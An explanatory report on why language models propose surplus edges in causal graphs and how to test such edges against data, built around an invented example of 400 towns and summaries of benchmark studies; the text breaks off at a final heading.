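# Hallucinated dependencies in causal graphs proposed by language models: how they arise and how to check them against data

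## What an edge in a causal graph claims, and when it is a hallucination

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another, called an edge, means that the first variable directly influences the second. Epidemiologists, economists and engineers draw these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed a variable, because they cannot work this out from correlations alone. The graphs are hard to construct because experiments cost money and are sometimes unethical, observational data often fit several graphs equally well, and expert knowledge is slow to collect. So since about 2022, researchers have tried giving large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the names of the variables, sometimes with a one-line description of each, and asking which causes which.

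Causal graphs proposed by language models tend to contain too many arrows. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) relay the concern that the models are prone to "hallucinated causal relations", which they describe as "assigning causality where none exists". Whether a particular arrow is a hallucination depends on what an arrow means, which is much more than that two variables are associated.

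One invented example will serve from here to the end. Someone has records for 400 towns with four variables: altitude (A), average winter temperature (M), household use of heating fuel (F) and the number of days a year with ice on the roads (I). Since the towns are invented, their true graph is a matter of decree:

A → M, M → F, M → I

High towns have colder winters. Cold winters make people burn more fuel, and they put ice on the roads. Altitude, winter temperature, fuel use and road ice do not influence each other in any other way.

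### Parents, tables and the list of variables

This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which means that every edge has a direction and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow into it. Temperature is the only parent of both fuel use and road ice, altitude is the only parent of temperature, and altitude has no parents. The descendants of a variable are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows, so the other three variables are all descendants of altitude.

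A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a probability distribution that fits it. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, define the fit by independence: wherever the graph implies that some variables are independent, they must be independent in the distribution. The practical benefit is that a large joint distribution breaks up into small pieces, one for each variable given its parents:

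P(A, M, F, I) = P(A) · P(M | A) · P(F | M) · P(I | M)

When the variables take only a few values each, every piece is a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of the parents' values. For example, if we split temperature and fuel use at their medians, the table for fuel use has two rows, one for cold winters and one for mild ones. If the variables are roughly bell-shaped and have the correlation of −0.60 that we will see in the towns data, the chance of high fuel use is about 0.70 in cold winters and about 0.30 in mild ones.

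An edge from X to Y claims that X directly causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains "directly" in terms of intervention: X is a parent of Y if there is some way of fixing all the other variables in the model such that changing X still makes a difference to Y. Suppose a town's altitude affects its fuel use only through its winter temperature. If the temperature were held at minus two degrees, moving the town up or down the hillside would not change its fuel use. There is therefore no edge from altitude to fuel use, although altitude affects fuel use indirectly.

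That answer depends on temperature being on the list. Without it, A → F is a correct edge, because no other variable on the list carries the influence. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which smoking damages the lungs and lung damage leads to respiratory disease. An expert given only smoking and respiratory disease should draw an edge between them, but should remove it if lung damage is added to the variables, even though neither the world nor the expert's knowledge of it has changed.

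### Which independences follow from a graph

Three variables can be connected in three basic ways, which *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) calls chain, fork and collider. Altitude, temperature and fuel use form a chain, A → M → F. Fuel use and road ice form a fork with temperature in the middle, F ← M → I. In both cases the outer variables correlate, but the correlation disappears among towns with the same winter temperature. This is called conditional independence, which means that two variables carry no information about each other once we know the values of certain others.

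With a collider, by contrast, holding the middle variable fixed creates a dependence between two unrelated causes. Suppose the list also included average house size, and that house size was unrelated to temperature across all towns. Both would influence fuel use, so their arrows would meet there. Among towns that burn the same amount of fuel, the colder ones would tend to have smaller houses.

Under the Markov condition, which covers all such cases, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For the towns, this means that any two of altitude, fuel use and road ice are independent given temperature.

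The Markov condition implies only independences. It does not guarantee that variables joined by an edge will look related, so researchers usually add faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness can fail when two influences cancel. The effect of altitude on fuel use through temperature is (−0.50) × (−0.60) = +0.30, in units of standard deviations. If altitude also had a direct effect of exactly −0.30, say because mountain houses are smaller, the two effects would cancel, and altitude and fuel use would be uncorrelated despite the two causal routes between them. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) gives the general case for a linear model: with effects a and b along the chain and c for the direct edge, the correlation vanishes when ab + c = 0. Exact cancellation is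 very unlikely, because in linear models the parameter values that produce it form a set of measure zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a rule of method, which is to prefer the graph that explains an independence over one that merely permits it.

Causal minimality is a weaker demand, and for surplus edges it is the one that matters. It requires that no edge can go without the graph then implying an independence that fails. Peters and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this comes down to a requirement on each edge separately: every variable must still depend on each of its parents once one knows the values of its other parents. (In the cancelling example both routes pass, since altitude does affect fuel use at a fixed temperature. That is why minimality is weaker than faithfulness.)

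Without minimality, there would be little reason to reject a surplus edge. Adding A → F to the true towns graph produces a graph that implies fewer independences, all of which hold, so it still satisfies the Markov condition. Experiments would not refute it either, because the added arrow can have a strength of zero, and the graph then predicts every intervention correctly. Peters and colleagues accept that, on their definition, a system can have several true causal graphs. Minimality singles out the unique smallest one, which is what "the true graph" means here.

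Independence tests cannot always determine the direction of an edge. The chain A → M → F, the same chain reversed, and the fork A ← M → F all imply only that altitude and fuel use are independent given temperature. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. Three other graphs are equivalent to the true towns graph. In one of them, road ice sets the winter temperature, and the winter temperature sets the altitude of the town. This is plainly absurd, but the independences in the data are no evidence against it.

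### Two ways of asking a language model

The survey *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those that prompt a language model about one pair of variables at a time and those that aim to produce the full graph.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, use a simple form of the pairwise method. For every ordered pair of variables, they ask the model a yes-or-no question, whether the first directly causes the second, and add an edge for each yes. A graph with n variables requires n(n − 1) questions, so the towns require 12 and the largest network they study, with 186 variables, requires 34,410. Because the model answers each question separately, it can say yes to both directions for the same pair or produce a cycle of edges.

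Other prompts offer more answers. The one in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) lists all the variables, then gives four options for each pair: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, neither, or do not know. None of these options describes an indirect influence, such as that of altitude on fuel use. The option for "altitude causes fuel use" includes the phrase "directly influencing", and the "neither" option denies any causal relationship, so both are wrong.

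Pairwise questions can produce false edges even when a perfect expert answers them. Vashishtha and colleagues imagine an expert who knows the true graph but hears only two variable names at a time, and who answers yes whenever a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The resulting graph has a false edge from each variable to every descendant that is not also its child (a variable at the end of a single arrow from it). In the towns example, altitude has three descendants but only one child, so the expert adds two false edges, A → F and A → I. Temperature adds none, because both of its descendants are its children. The expert still gets the causal order right, meaning which variables come before which, so Vashishtha and colleagues prefer to ask for the order rather than the graph.

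The alternative is to ask for the whole graph in one call. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PromptBN. The model receives the name, description and distribution of every variable and returns the structure twice, as a list of parents for each variable and as a list of edges. A program then checks that the two lists agree and that the edges form no directed cycle. If either check fails, it asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model at least has all the variables in its prompt when it judges whether an edge is direct, but the checks test only the graph's form, so a graph full of false edges can pass them. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) takes a breadth-first approach that falls between the two methods. The model names everything connected to one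 variable before moving on to the next, so the number of questions grows with the number of variables rather than with its square.

### The graph proposed for the towns

Suppose a language model receives the four names and returns five edges: A → M, M → F, M → I, A → F and I → F. In this report, "proposed graph" always means the graph as the language model gives it, before anyone checks it against data. This proposed graph contains all three true edges and two extra ones, A → F and I → F. The model may have added A → F because mountain towns do burn more fuel, and I → F because a winter with many icy days sounds like one with large heating bills.

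The 400 towns show these correlations:

| | Altitude (A) | Winter temperature (M) | Heating fuel (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature (M) | −0.50 | | |
| Heating fuel (F) | 0.33 | −0.60 | |
| Road ice (I) | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

With 400 towns, all six correlations are far too large to be due to chance, so someone looking only at the correlations would accept both surplus edges. Yet the true graph explains the correlations without those edges. If the relations are linear, the correlation between the two ends of a chain or fork is the product of the correlations along the path. For altitude and fuel use, that product is 0.30, compared with 0.33 in the sample, a difference well within sampling error. It is 0.30 for road ice and fuel use and 0.25 for altitude and road ice, both of which match the table.

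### False edges and hallucinated dependencies

A false edge is an edge that is absent from the true graph. The true graph is rarely available except in invented examples, so researchers who measure error rates use a published reference graph instead. Kumar and colleagues point out that an edge they count as false may still be causally valid, because its absence from the reference graph may come from choices the graph's builders made.

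False edges come in four kinds:

- An irrelevant edge joins two variables neither of which causes the other and which share no cause. The four towns variables offer no example, because each pair has some causal connection. An arrow from the number of letters in a town's name to its fuel use would be one.
- An indirect edge draws as direct an influence that runs wholly through another variable in the graph. A → F is indirect, since the influence runs through temperature.
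- A common-cause edge joins two variables that are related only because a third causes both. I → F is of this kind, with temperature as the third variable, and F → I would be as well.
- A reversed edge joins two variables that really are directly related, but points the wrong way, as M → A would.

Kumar and colleagues use a coarser division into reversed, indirect and other, where both irrelevant and common-cause edges count as "other". The finer division is worth keeping because the kinds differ in which checks they fail. An irrelevant edge tends to fail a simple correlation test. An indirect or common-cause edge passes that test and fails only when the test holds the right third variable fixed, while a reversed edge can pass every independence test.

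A hallucinated dependency is something else again: an edge in a proposed graph that asserts a direct influence for which the data give no support. Wu and colleagues' gloss turns on whether the causality exists. This definition turns on the data at hand, so that one can apply it without knowing the truth, and as a result the two properties can come apart:

| | The edge is true | The edge is false |
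|---|---|---|
| These data support it | M → F, in the 400 towns | F → M, which rests on the same correlation; I → F, if nobody recorded temperature |
| These data do not support it | A → M, in a sample of ten towns, or of towns that all lie near 200 metres | A → F and I → F, among towns with equal winters |

The lower left cell is a problem because the definition counts a true edge there as a hallucinated dependency. With only ten towns, a correlation of −0.50 is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the towns all lie at about the same height, altitude varies too little for its effect to show, however many towns are sampled. The label therefore always depends on the dataset, and someone who deletes an edge because of a small or uniform sample may be deleting a true one.

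The upper right cell holds the false edges that pass the check against data. An edge can end up there because it is reversed or because of a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two measured ones. If the records lacked temperature, road ice and fuel use would still correlate at 0.30, and altitude, the only other variable left, would explain just part of that correlation. Peters and colleagues observe that when the common cause in a fork is missing, no DAG over the two remaining variables is correct. An arrow in either direction implies effects that an experiment would not find, and the graph with no arrow implies an independence that the data contradict.

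Recording the common cause crudely can have a similar result. If the records list each winter only as "cold" or "mild", towns in the cold group still differ in how cold they are, so road ice and fuel use still correlate within it, at about 0.14 if the variables are normally distributed. With 400 towns, a test will usually detect this correlation, and the edge I → F will look supported by the data.

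Sample selection can also create support for a false edge, as Spirtes and Zhang warn. For example, the records might cover only towns that received a hardship grant, which required either large fuel bills or icy roads. Among grant towns with the same winter, one with small bills must have had icy roads, so fuel bills and icy roads are statistically dependent although neither influences the other. Spirtes and Zhang also point to variables that overlap by definition, such as a year's economic output and January's, which correlate because one is part of the other.

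This also applies to graphs that people draw. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) note in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* that graphs from human experts can conflict with real data surprisingly often. The reasons they give include unidentified common causes and independence tests that produce too many false positives. A dependence where the graph has no edge may mean that the expert left out an edge, but it may equally mean that a variable is missing from the data.

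## Why language models propose edges the data do not support

The model that proposed A → F and I → F saw only four variable names, not the records of the 400 towns, so both edges must have come from its training text and the wording of the question. There are five plausible explanations for edges like these, and more than one can be true. Experiments support some of them, while others are inferences that fit the errors but that nobody has tested directly.

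### Recall from text

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models answer causal questions by repeating causal statements from their training text. Its main example, that altitude lowers temperature, is also the first edge of the towns graph. Someone could learn this by measuring both in many places and fitting a model to the numbers, or by reading the Wikipedia article that reports the result. Language models learn in the second way, from text that also contains false statements, which would explain why they are only sometimes right.

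The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data cannot settle what an intervention would do unless someone adds causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues argue that text, though observational, already contains causal assumptions and experimental results that people have written down. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and training rewarded repeating it. They have not proved this, because a proof would require tracing the statements behind each answer, which they consider close to infeasible. They instead test only whether models give the right answers. The models did poorly on six small graphs. GPT-3's graph changed when the question was reworded, and two other models, Luminous and OPT, drew more than half of all possible edges on almost every graph.

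In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) could partly trace models' causal answers to their training text, because the developers of two models, OLMo and BLOOM, have published it. They counted how often the text states each causal relation in their tests, then compared the counts with the models' accuracy. The models were more accurate on relations that the text states more often. On a set of six reference graphs, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo but only 0.40 for BLOOM. Both figures come from groups of relations rather than single ones, which makes the pattern look more regular than it is.

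The training text also contains errors. OLMo's training data include "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times. Feng and colleagues measured the model's confidence in a relation by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the share of yes answers. Confidence in a true relation tended to be lower when the reverse statement was more common relative to the true one.

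These correlations don't show whether frequency itself matters, because relations that people mention often may also be easier in other ways. To test this, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into ordinary documents, and trained OLMo further on them. Accuracy rose as the number of insertions went from 0 to 10, 100 and 1,000. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added increasing numbers of reversed or negated ones, the model's confidence in the correct relation fell. The words had no prior meaning, so repetition is the only good explanation. These results are experimental evidence for recall, at least in a model with seven billion parameters.

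It is less clear how a model arrives at an edge that few people have stated, such as I → F. Presumably it extrapolates from similar sentences, which could lead it to reverse an edge if it barely distinguishes a causal claim from its reverse. Programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, have this problem. Feng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.99 between the two smoking sentences, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Those programs are separate from the models that propose graphs, so this only suggests where reversed edges might come from.

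If a language model proposes edges mainly from recall, it should have little to offer when the variable names are meaningless. *CauScientist* (2026), which describes a system that pairs a language model with a statistical check, acknowledges that the model has no domain knowledge to contribute when variable names are masked.

### How direct influence gets lost

Recall does harm partly because people mostly write that one thing affects another, without saying whether the effect is direct. Plenty of people have written that mountain towns need more heating, but hardly anyone has written that altitude makes no difference to fuel use among towns with equally cold winters, which would rule out A → F. This explanation is an inference. Feng and colleagues counted statements about pairs of variables, so their results cannot confirm it.

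The ordinary meaning of "cause" adds to the problem because it includes indirect causes. Zečević and colleagues asked models questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" and marked yes as correct. GPT-4 got every such question right, though the questions may have been in its training data. By the same logic, altitude causes fuel use. Someone who asks a model whether one variable causes another and draws an edge for every yes will therefore draw edges for indirect causes even when the model's answers are correct, and a model that reasons better will not fix that.

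The perfect expert that Vashishtha and colleagues imagine adds two false edges to the towns graph in this way, and the number grows quickly in longer chains. In a chain of n variables, the expert says yes to all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Only n − 1 of these are true edges, so the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 are false. For example, a chain of ten variables has 9 true edges, and the expert adds 36 false ones.

The perfect expert never produces a cycle, because no variable in a DAG can be its own descendant. A cycle is therefore a sign of some further mistake, and language models produce many cycles. When Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairwise questions about Child, a benchmark network with 20 variables, the answers from GPT-3.5 contained more than 3,000 cycles and those from GPT-4 more than 10,000. The structural Hamming distance, which is the number of edges to add, delete or reverse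 to turn one graph into another, was 177 for GPT-3.5 and 148 for GPT-4, in a network with only 190 pairs of variables. Human annotators with a technical education but no training in causality also produced cycles, averaging three on a seven-variable network.

A cycle could arise among the towns. Icy roads keep people at home, so they burn more fuel. Burning fuel warms the climate, and warmer winters mean less ice. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they form the cycle I → F → M → I.

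To address this, Vashishtha and colleagues ask about three variables at a time, forbid cycles among the three, and settle each pair by a vote over the answers. With GPT-3.5, this reduced the distance on Child from 177 to 28 and removed the cycles. Including a third variable seems to correct much of the confusion between direct and indirect effects, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of the worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 tie-breaker and final pruning of uncertain edges that the method also included. Pairwise questions with worked examples, reasoning and a list of all the variable names reduced the distance only to 138, so those parts alone do not explain the improvement.

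### Claims that hold in general but not in these data

A causal claim can be true in most places but unsupported by a particular dataset. Suppose the councils of all 400 towns salted every road before each frost. Cold winters generally cause icy roads, but there would be little evidence of M → I in these records. The effect can also depend on the time span. A cold winter raises fuel use that year, but over thirty years cold towns may insulate their houses, which would reduce the difference in fuel use between cold and warm towns. A prompt that contains only variable names gives the model no information about the salting or the time span.

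Models do change their answers when given information about a specific setting. Feng and colleagues took 100 well-established relations from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from the web, and had GPT-4o write scenarios that strengthened or weakened each one. For "rain causes flooding", a weakening scenario would be light rain in a city with good drains. GPT-4o answered yes 98 per cent of the time without a scenario and 60 per cent of the time with a weakening one. The yes answers in weakening scenarios are not necessarily errors, because a relation can be weaker in some setting and still exist. But the drop does show that GPT-4o answers about the general case when the question includes no scenario.

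Language models sometimes reproduce what is usually true even when the prompt contradicts it. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave ten models descriptions of business processes, such as handling a sales order, and asked for a diagram of the steps. In some descriptions, they had reversed the order of the steps or shuffled the labels. Each model received eight of these altered descriptions, and in 27 of the 80 cases the diagram clearly resembled the usual process more than the one described. When the models received event logs (records of which step followed which) instead of prose, the count was 20. Explicitly telling the models to ignore background knowledge reduced the counts to 13 for prose and 10 for logs. Model size did not predict how well a model kept to the evidence.

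These were process diagrams, and some of the altered processes were so absurd that a model might reasonably suspect a mistake. For example, the order confirmation went out before the customer had asked about anything. The explanation is therefore still an inference for causal graphs, but a fairly safe one when the model has seen only the variable names.

### The yes-or-no question

The prompt "does road ice cause fuel use?" suggests a possible cause to the model and sets no penalty for answering yes, whereas a statistical score might penalize each additional edge. One might therefore expect models to lean towards yes, as people do in surveys.

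The evidence that language models generally lean towards yes is poor. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions in two forms, one neutral with two named options (such as "valid" or "void") and one yes-or-no. In English, all five models shifted towards no in the yes-or-no form. Four did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where no means agreement. The texts were all legal documents and the pattern did not hold in German or Polish, so the result may not carry over to causal questions, but it does mean that nobody can assume a bias towards yes.

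Changing the format of the question affects models differently. Kumar and colleagues replaced the two yes-or-no questions about each pair with a single choice between the two directions and "no direct edge". With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the share of true edges found from 8 to 80 per cent, but added so many false edges that the graph as a whole got worse. This suggests that the yes-or-no format is not the main cause of false edges. Only one of the four models they tested improved on both of their overall measures, and not by much.

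The number of possible edges may explain more of the false ones than any bias in the model. A network with 100 variables has 9,900 ordered pairs, and if 150 of them are true edges, the other 9,750 are not. A model that is asked about every pair and correctly rejects 95 per cent of those 9,750 will still add about 490 false edges, more than three for every true one.

### Showing the model the data

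An obvious remedy is to put the data in the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how well models interpret such data, using a task that psychologists have long given to people. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each took a medicine and whether each recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the medicine, for instance 40 per cent in both groups. The model then rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was 0.

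The median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never gave a rating of 0, while Claude gave one in about 5 per cent of cases and Gemini in about 20 per cent. Ratings were no lower, and if anything slightly higher, for invented names such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", so recall of particular medical facts cannot be the whole explanation.

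There are several reasons to be cautious about these ratings. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may avoid the ends of any rating scale, and here the right answer was the lowest rating, so any error had to be upwards. They included no scenarios in which the medicine worked, so we can't tell whether the models would have given those higher ratings, which would mean that they had picked up something from the data. They also did not ask the models to reason step by step, and all three models are now old.

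A test without a rating scale gave a milder result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, a longer version of the work, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to write news headlines for 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations. Between 17.5 and 35.4 per cent of the headlines made a causal claim, including hedged ones. The comparable figure for press releases written by people is 22 per cent.

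Wu and colleagues suggest that data might not help because language models process numbers as pieces of text and do no arithmetic on them directly. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by proving a bound on how well a model can tell apart graphs that generate similar data, whether the model learns from examples in the prompt or from further training. The true towns graph and the same graph with a very weak A → F edge would be such a pair. Both arguments concern a model that judges the data on its own. A model that passes the numbers to a statistics program can avoid at least the first problem.

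Two benchmarks from late 2026 test models with such tools, and both use meaningless variable names, which takes recall out of the picture. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 small tables of data, with or without tools for correlations and independence tests. The table shows precision, the share of proposed edges that are in the true graph, and recall, the share of true edges that the model proposed, when the models could only observe:

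| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, data only | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools | 77% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, data only | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4, with tools | 68% | 9% |
| Random graphs | 35% | 25% |

Without tools, Sonnet's edges were hardly more precise than random ones. With tools, both models proposed far fewer directed edges, and only Sonnet became more precise. The test was hard, with 15 to 50 rows of data per graph, and the highest achievable recall was low because observational data often don't determine an edge's direction. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a calibration of their benchmark.

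In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to find the parents of one outcome by collecting observations and running experiments in a simulated system. Their results on tools are more encouraging, since basic statistical tools substantially improved the results of several families of models. In the most informative comparison, one mid-range model received data that someone else had collected. It found the right structure in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments had held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when it had the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables respond. If the other variables can respond, moving a town uphill also changes its fuel use, so altitude looks like a parent of the outcome even if it acts only through fuel use.

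Without guidance, the models seldom collected the first kind of data. In systems with linear relations, 94 per cent of the errors that Liu and colleagues could attribute arose before the model had made any comparison that would isolate a direct effect. Often the model already had enough observations to identify the parents but never ran the analysis. So newer models can interpret data well if someone chooses the right comparison for them. The step they miss is holding the third variable fixed, and the same omission leads models to propose A → F from names alone.

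### Whether recalled knowledge is still useful

Recalled knowledge can still be useful, because it may include correct facts that the data cannot provide. In the towns example, no independence test can distinguish A → M from M → A, but the direction can be looked up in any encyclopedia. Mohsin, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, find that a model's knowledge of what the variables mean orients such edges better than chance. *DMCD* (2026) reports that graphs drafted from variable descriptions considerably improved data-driven discovery on three real-world benchmarks, in industry, environmental monitoring and computing.

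Language models may do well on well-known benchmarks partly because they have memorised them. Feng and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, given part of the table for a popular set of cause-and-effect pairs, could fill in 61 per cent of the rest. Vashishtha and colleagues tried to guard against this by adding less familiar medical graphs to their tests.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) takes the strictest position, that language models may inspect data and explain methods but should supply no edges, directions or prior assumptions. Once they do, it argues, nobody can tell whether a conclusion came from the data or from a hallucinated mechanism. Mohsin and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a wrong proposal can exclude the true graph. How serious this is depends on how the analyst uses the proposal. A test on the 400 towns can remove A → F if the analyst treats it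 as a candidate, but not if the analyst makes it a fixed constraint.

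## How often proposed edges are wrong, and whether confidence shows which

An analyst who treats proposed edges as candidates needs to know roughly how many are false. Kumar and colleagues measured this for 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took six published Bayesian networks as reference graphs and asked each model about every ordered pair of variables, using five prompts. The plainest prompt gave only the variable names and the subject area. The others added definitions, and some also added worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or both. The six graphs have 41,354 ordered pairs in total, so the models answered about 2.5 million questions.

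The table shows the averages for the five larger models, which have at least 31 billion parameters:

| Reference graph | Variables | Reference edges | Precision | Recall | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 8 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 6 |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 0.216 | 0.597 | 61 |
| COVID (vaccine risks) | 20 | 26 | 0.412 | 0.545 | 40 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 39 | 0.069 | 0.505 | 333 |
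| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 0.086 | 0.593 | 923 |
| Munin1 (muscle recordings) | 186 | 273 | 0.018 | 0.480 | 9,256 |

The distances in the last column are converted from normalised figures. An empty graph's distance equals the number of reference edges, since each would have to be added. AsiaM is therefore the only one of the six where the average proposed graph was closer to the reference than an empty graph. On Munin1, the models found about half of the true edges, but more than 98 per cent of the edges they proposed were false.

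The models did better than random guessing. On the COVID graph, 41 per cent of the pairs the larger models picked were edges, compared with about 7 per cent of pairs picked at random. On Munin1 the figures were 1.8 and 0.8 per cent, a much smaller advantage. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on most graphs, but on Munin1 both groups had an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.031.

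With more elaborate prompts, the models tended to find more true edges but also propose more false ones. Given only the variables' names, they answered yes with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for between 10 and 17 per cent of the pairs that have no edge, depending on the kind of pair. With worked examples and reasoning, they did so for between 43 and 55 per cent. The examples may partly explain the increase. The answer was yes in three of the five, although fewer than one pair in five is an edge in each of the six graphs. The two pairs for which the answer was no were exercise and income, and height and intelligence, so no example showed an indirect influence like that of altitude on fuel use.

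### Risky pairs and common errors

Kumar and colleagues also sorted the pairs without an edge by how the two variables are related in the reference graph. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives each kind's share of all the false edges:

| Kind of pair | Questions | False edges | Rate of false edges | Share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 29,559 | 10,644 | 36.0% | 1.5% |
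| Indirect | 161,520 | 64,568 | 40.0% | 9.1% |
| Other | 2,256,303 | 637,205 | 28.2% | 89.4% |

A model is most likely to be wrong about an indirect pair, and the error rate was higher for indirect pairs than for "other" pairs on all six graphs. But nearly all the false edges join "other" pairs, because 92 per cent of the pairs without an edge are of that kind. Munin1, a large network with obscure variable names, accounts for 83 per cent of the questions, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that network.

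The share of false edges that comes from each type of pair depends heavily on the graph. In the towns graph, three of the 12 ordered pairs are true edges, three are reversed, two are indirect and four are "other". At the pooled rates, a model would add on average 1.1 reversed edges, 0.8 indirect ones and 1.1 others. That is three false edges and at most three true ones, and "other" pairs would supply 38 per cent of the false edges instead of 89.

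"Other" includes irrelevant pairs, common-cause pairs, and pairs that run backwards along a chain, such as F → A. The table therefore can't show how often a common cause leads a model to propose a wrong edge.

The wording of the prompts may have inflated the rate for indirect pairs. All five use the question "does A cause B?" Three mention directness only in the request for a confidence, and the instructions in the two that request reasoning don't mention it at all. Altitude does cause fuel use, so "yes" is a fair answer to that question. Kumar and colleagues also tried a three-way question that makes directness explicit, but the four models they tested with it still drew an edge for between 13 and 91 per cent of the pairs on Munin1 that have none. Two of the four missed every true edge on Munin1 that ran from the second variable in the question to the first, which suggests that they were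 responding partly to the order of the names.

### Why another study found a different mix

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, found far fewer unrelated pairs among the false edges. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 26 networks with 8 to 70 variables. Of the false edges, 7 per cent were reversed, 31 per cent were indirect, 30 per cent joined variables with a common cause, and the remaining third or so fit none of these categories. Under the coarser division, the common-cause edges and the remainder would both count as "other", for a total of about 62 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the table above.

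Much of the difference probably comes from how the question was asked. Kitson and Constantinou gave the models the whole list of variables and asked for a graph containing only edges they rated at least 50 per cent likely. A model that chooses which edges to name doesn't have to reject thousands of unrelated pairs one by one. It names pairs that seem connected, so its mistakes are mostly about how they are connected.

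For each network, they also merged 18 responses (three models, two prompts and three repeats) and kept edges with an average probability of at least 0.3. An edge with a probability of 0.9 in every response that includes it must appear in at least six of the 18 responses to be kept. This should remove many one-off mistakes but leave the ones that models repeat. The lack of any network as large as Munin1 also matters.

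Both studies include Hepar2, which allows a rough comparison on the same graph. The merged responses had an F1 of 0.421, while the larger models that answered pairwise questions averaged 0.143. The studies used different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the question and the merging.

The two studies' results on direction seem to disagree because the studies measured different things. Kitson and Constantinou found that 96 per cent of the true edges the language models detected pointed the right way. The other study's 36 per cent rate for reversed pairs includes cases where a model's answer was yes for both directions, so it does not mean that 36 per cent of true edges were reversed.

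A fairer test of the question itself comes from Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *CausalGraphBench*, a collection of 35 reference graphs from public repositories and academic papers. They gave GPT-4o the same information about each graph and varied only the method. On graphs with up to ten variables, the averages were:

| Method | False edges per reference edge | Missed edges per reference edge |
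|---|---|---|
| One question per pair | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| One question per three variables | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| Breadth-first | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Whole graph in one question | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Pairwise questions found more true edges than a single question about the whole graph, but produced almost six times as many false ones. Asking about three variables at a time did poorly, which is surprising because Vashishtha and colleagues greatly reduced errors on the Child network that way. Their version included further steps, such as pruning uncertain edges, and Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reproduced others' methods exactly.

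Asking for the whole graph is therefore the better default, but it still produces many errors. Over all 35 graphs, GPT-4o's distance with this method was on average 1.0 per reference edge, the same as for an empty graph. This measure counts a reversed edge as two errors, which makes it slightly harsher than usual. If the mix of false edges that Kitson and Constantinou found is typical, those that remain may also be harder to remove, because a simple correlation test does not catch indirect and common-cause edges.

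### Memorised graphs and disputed references

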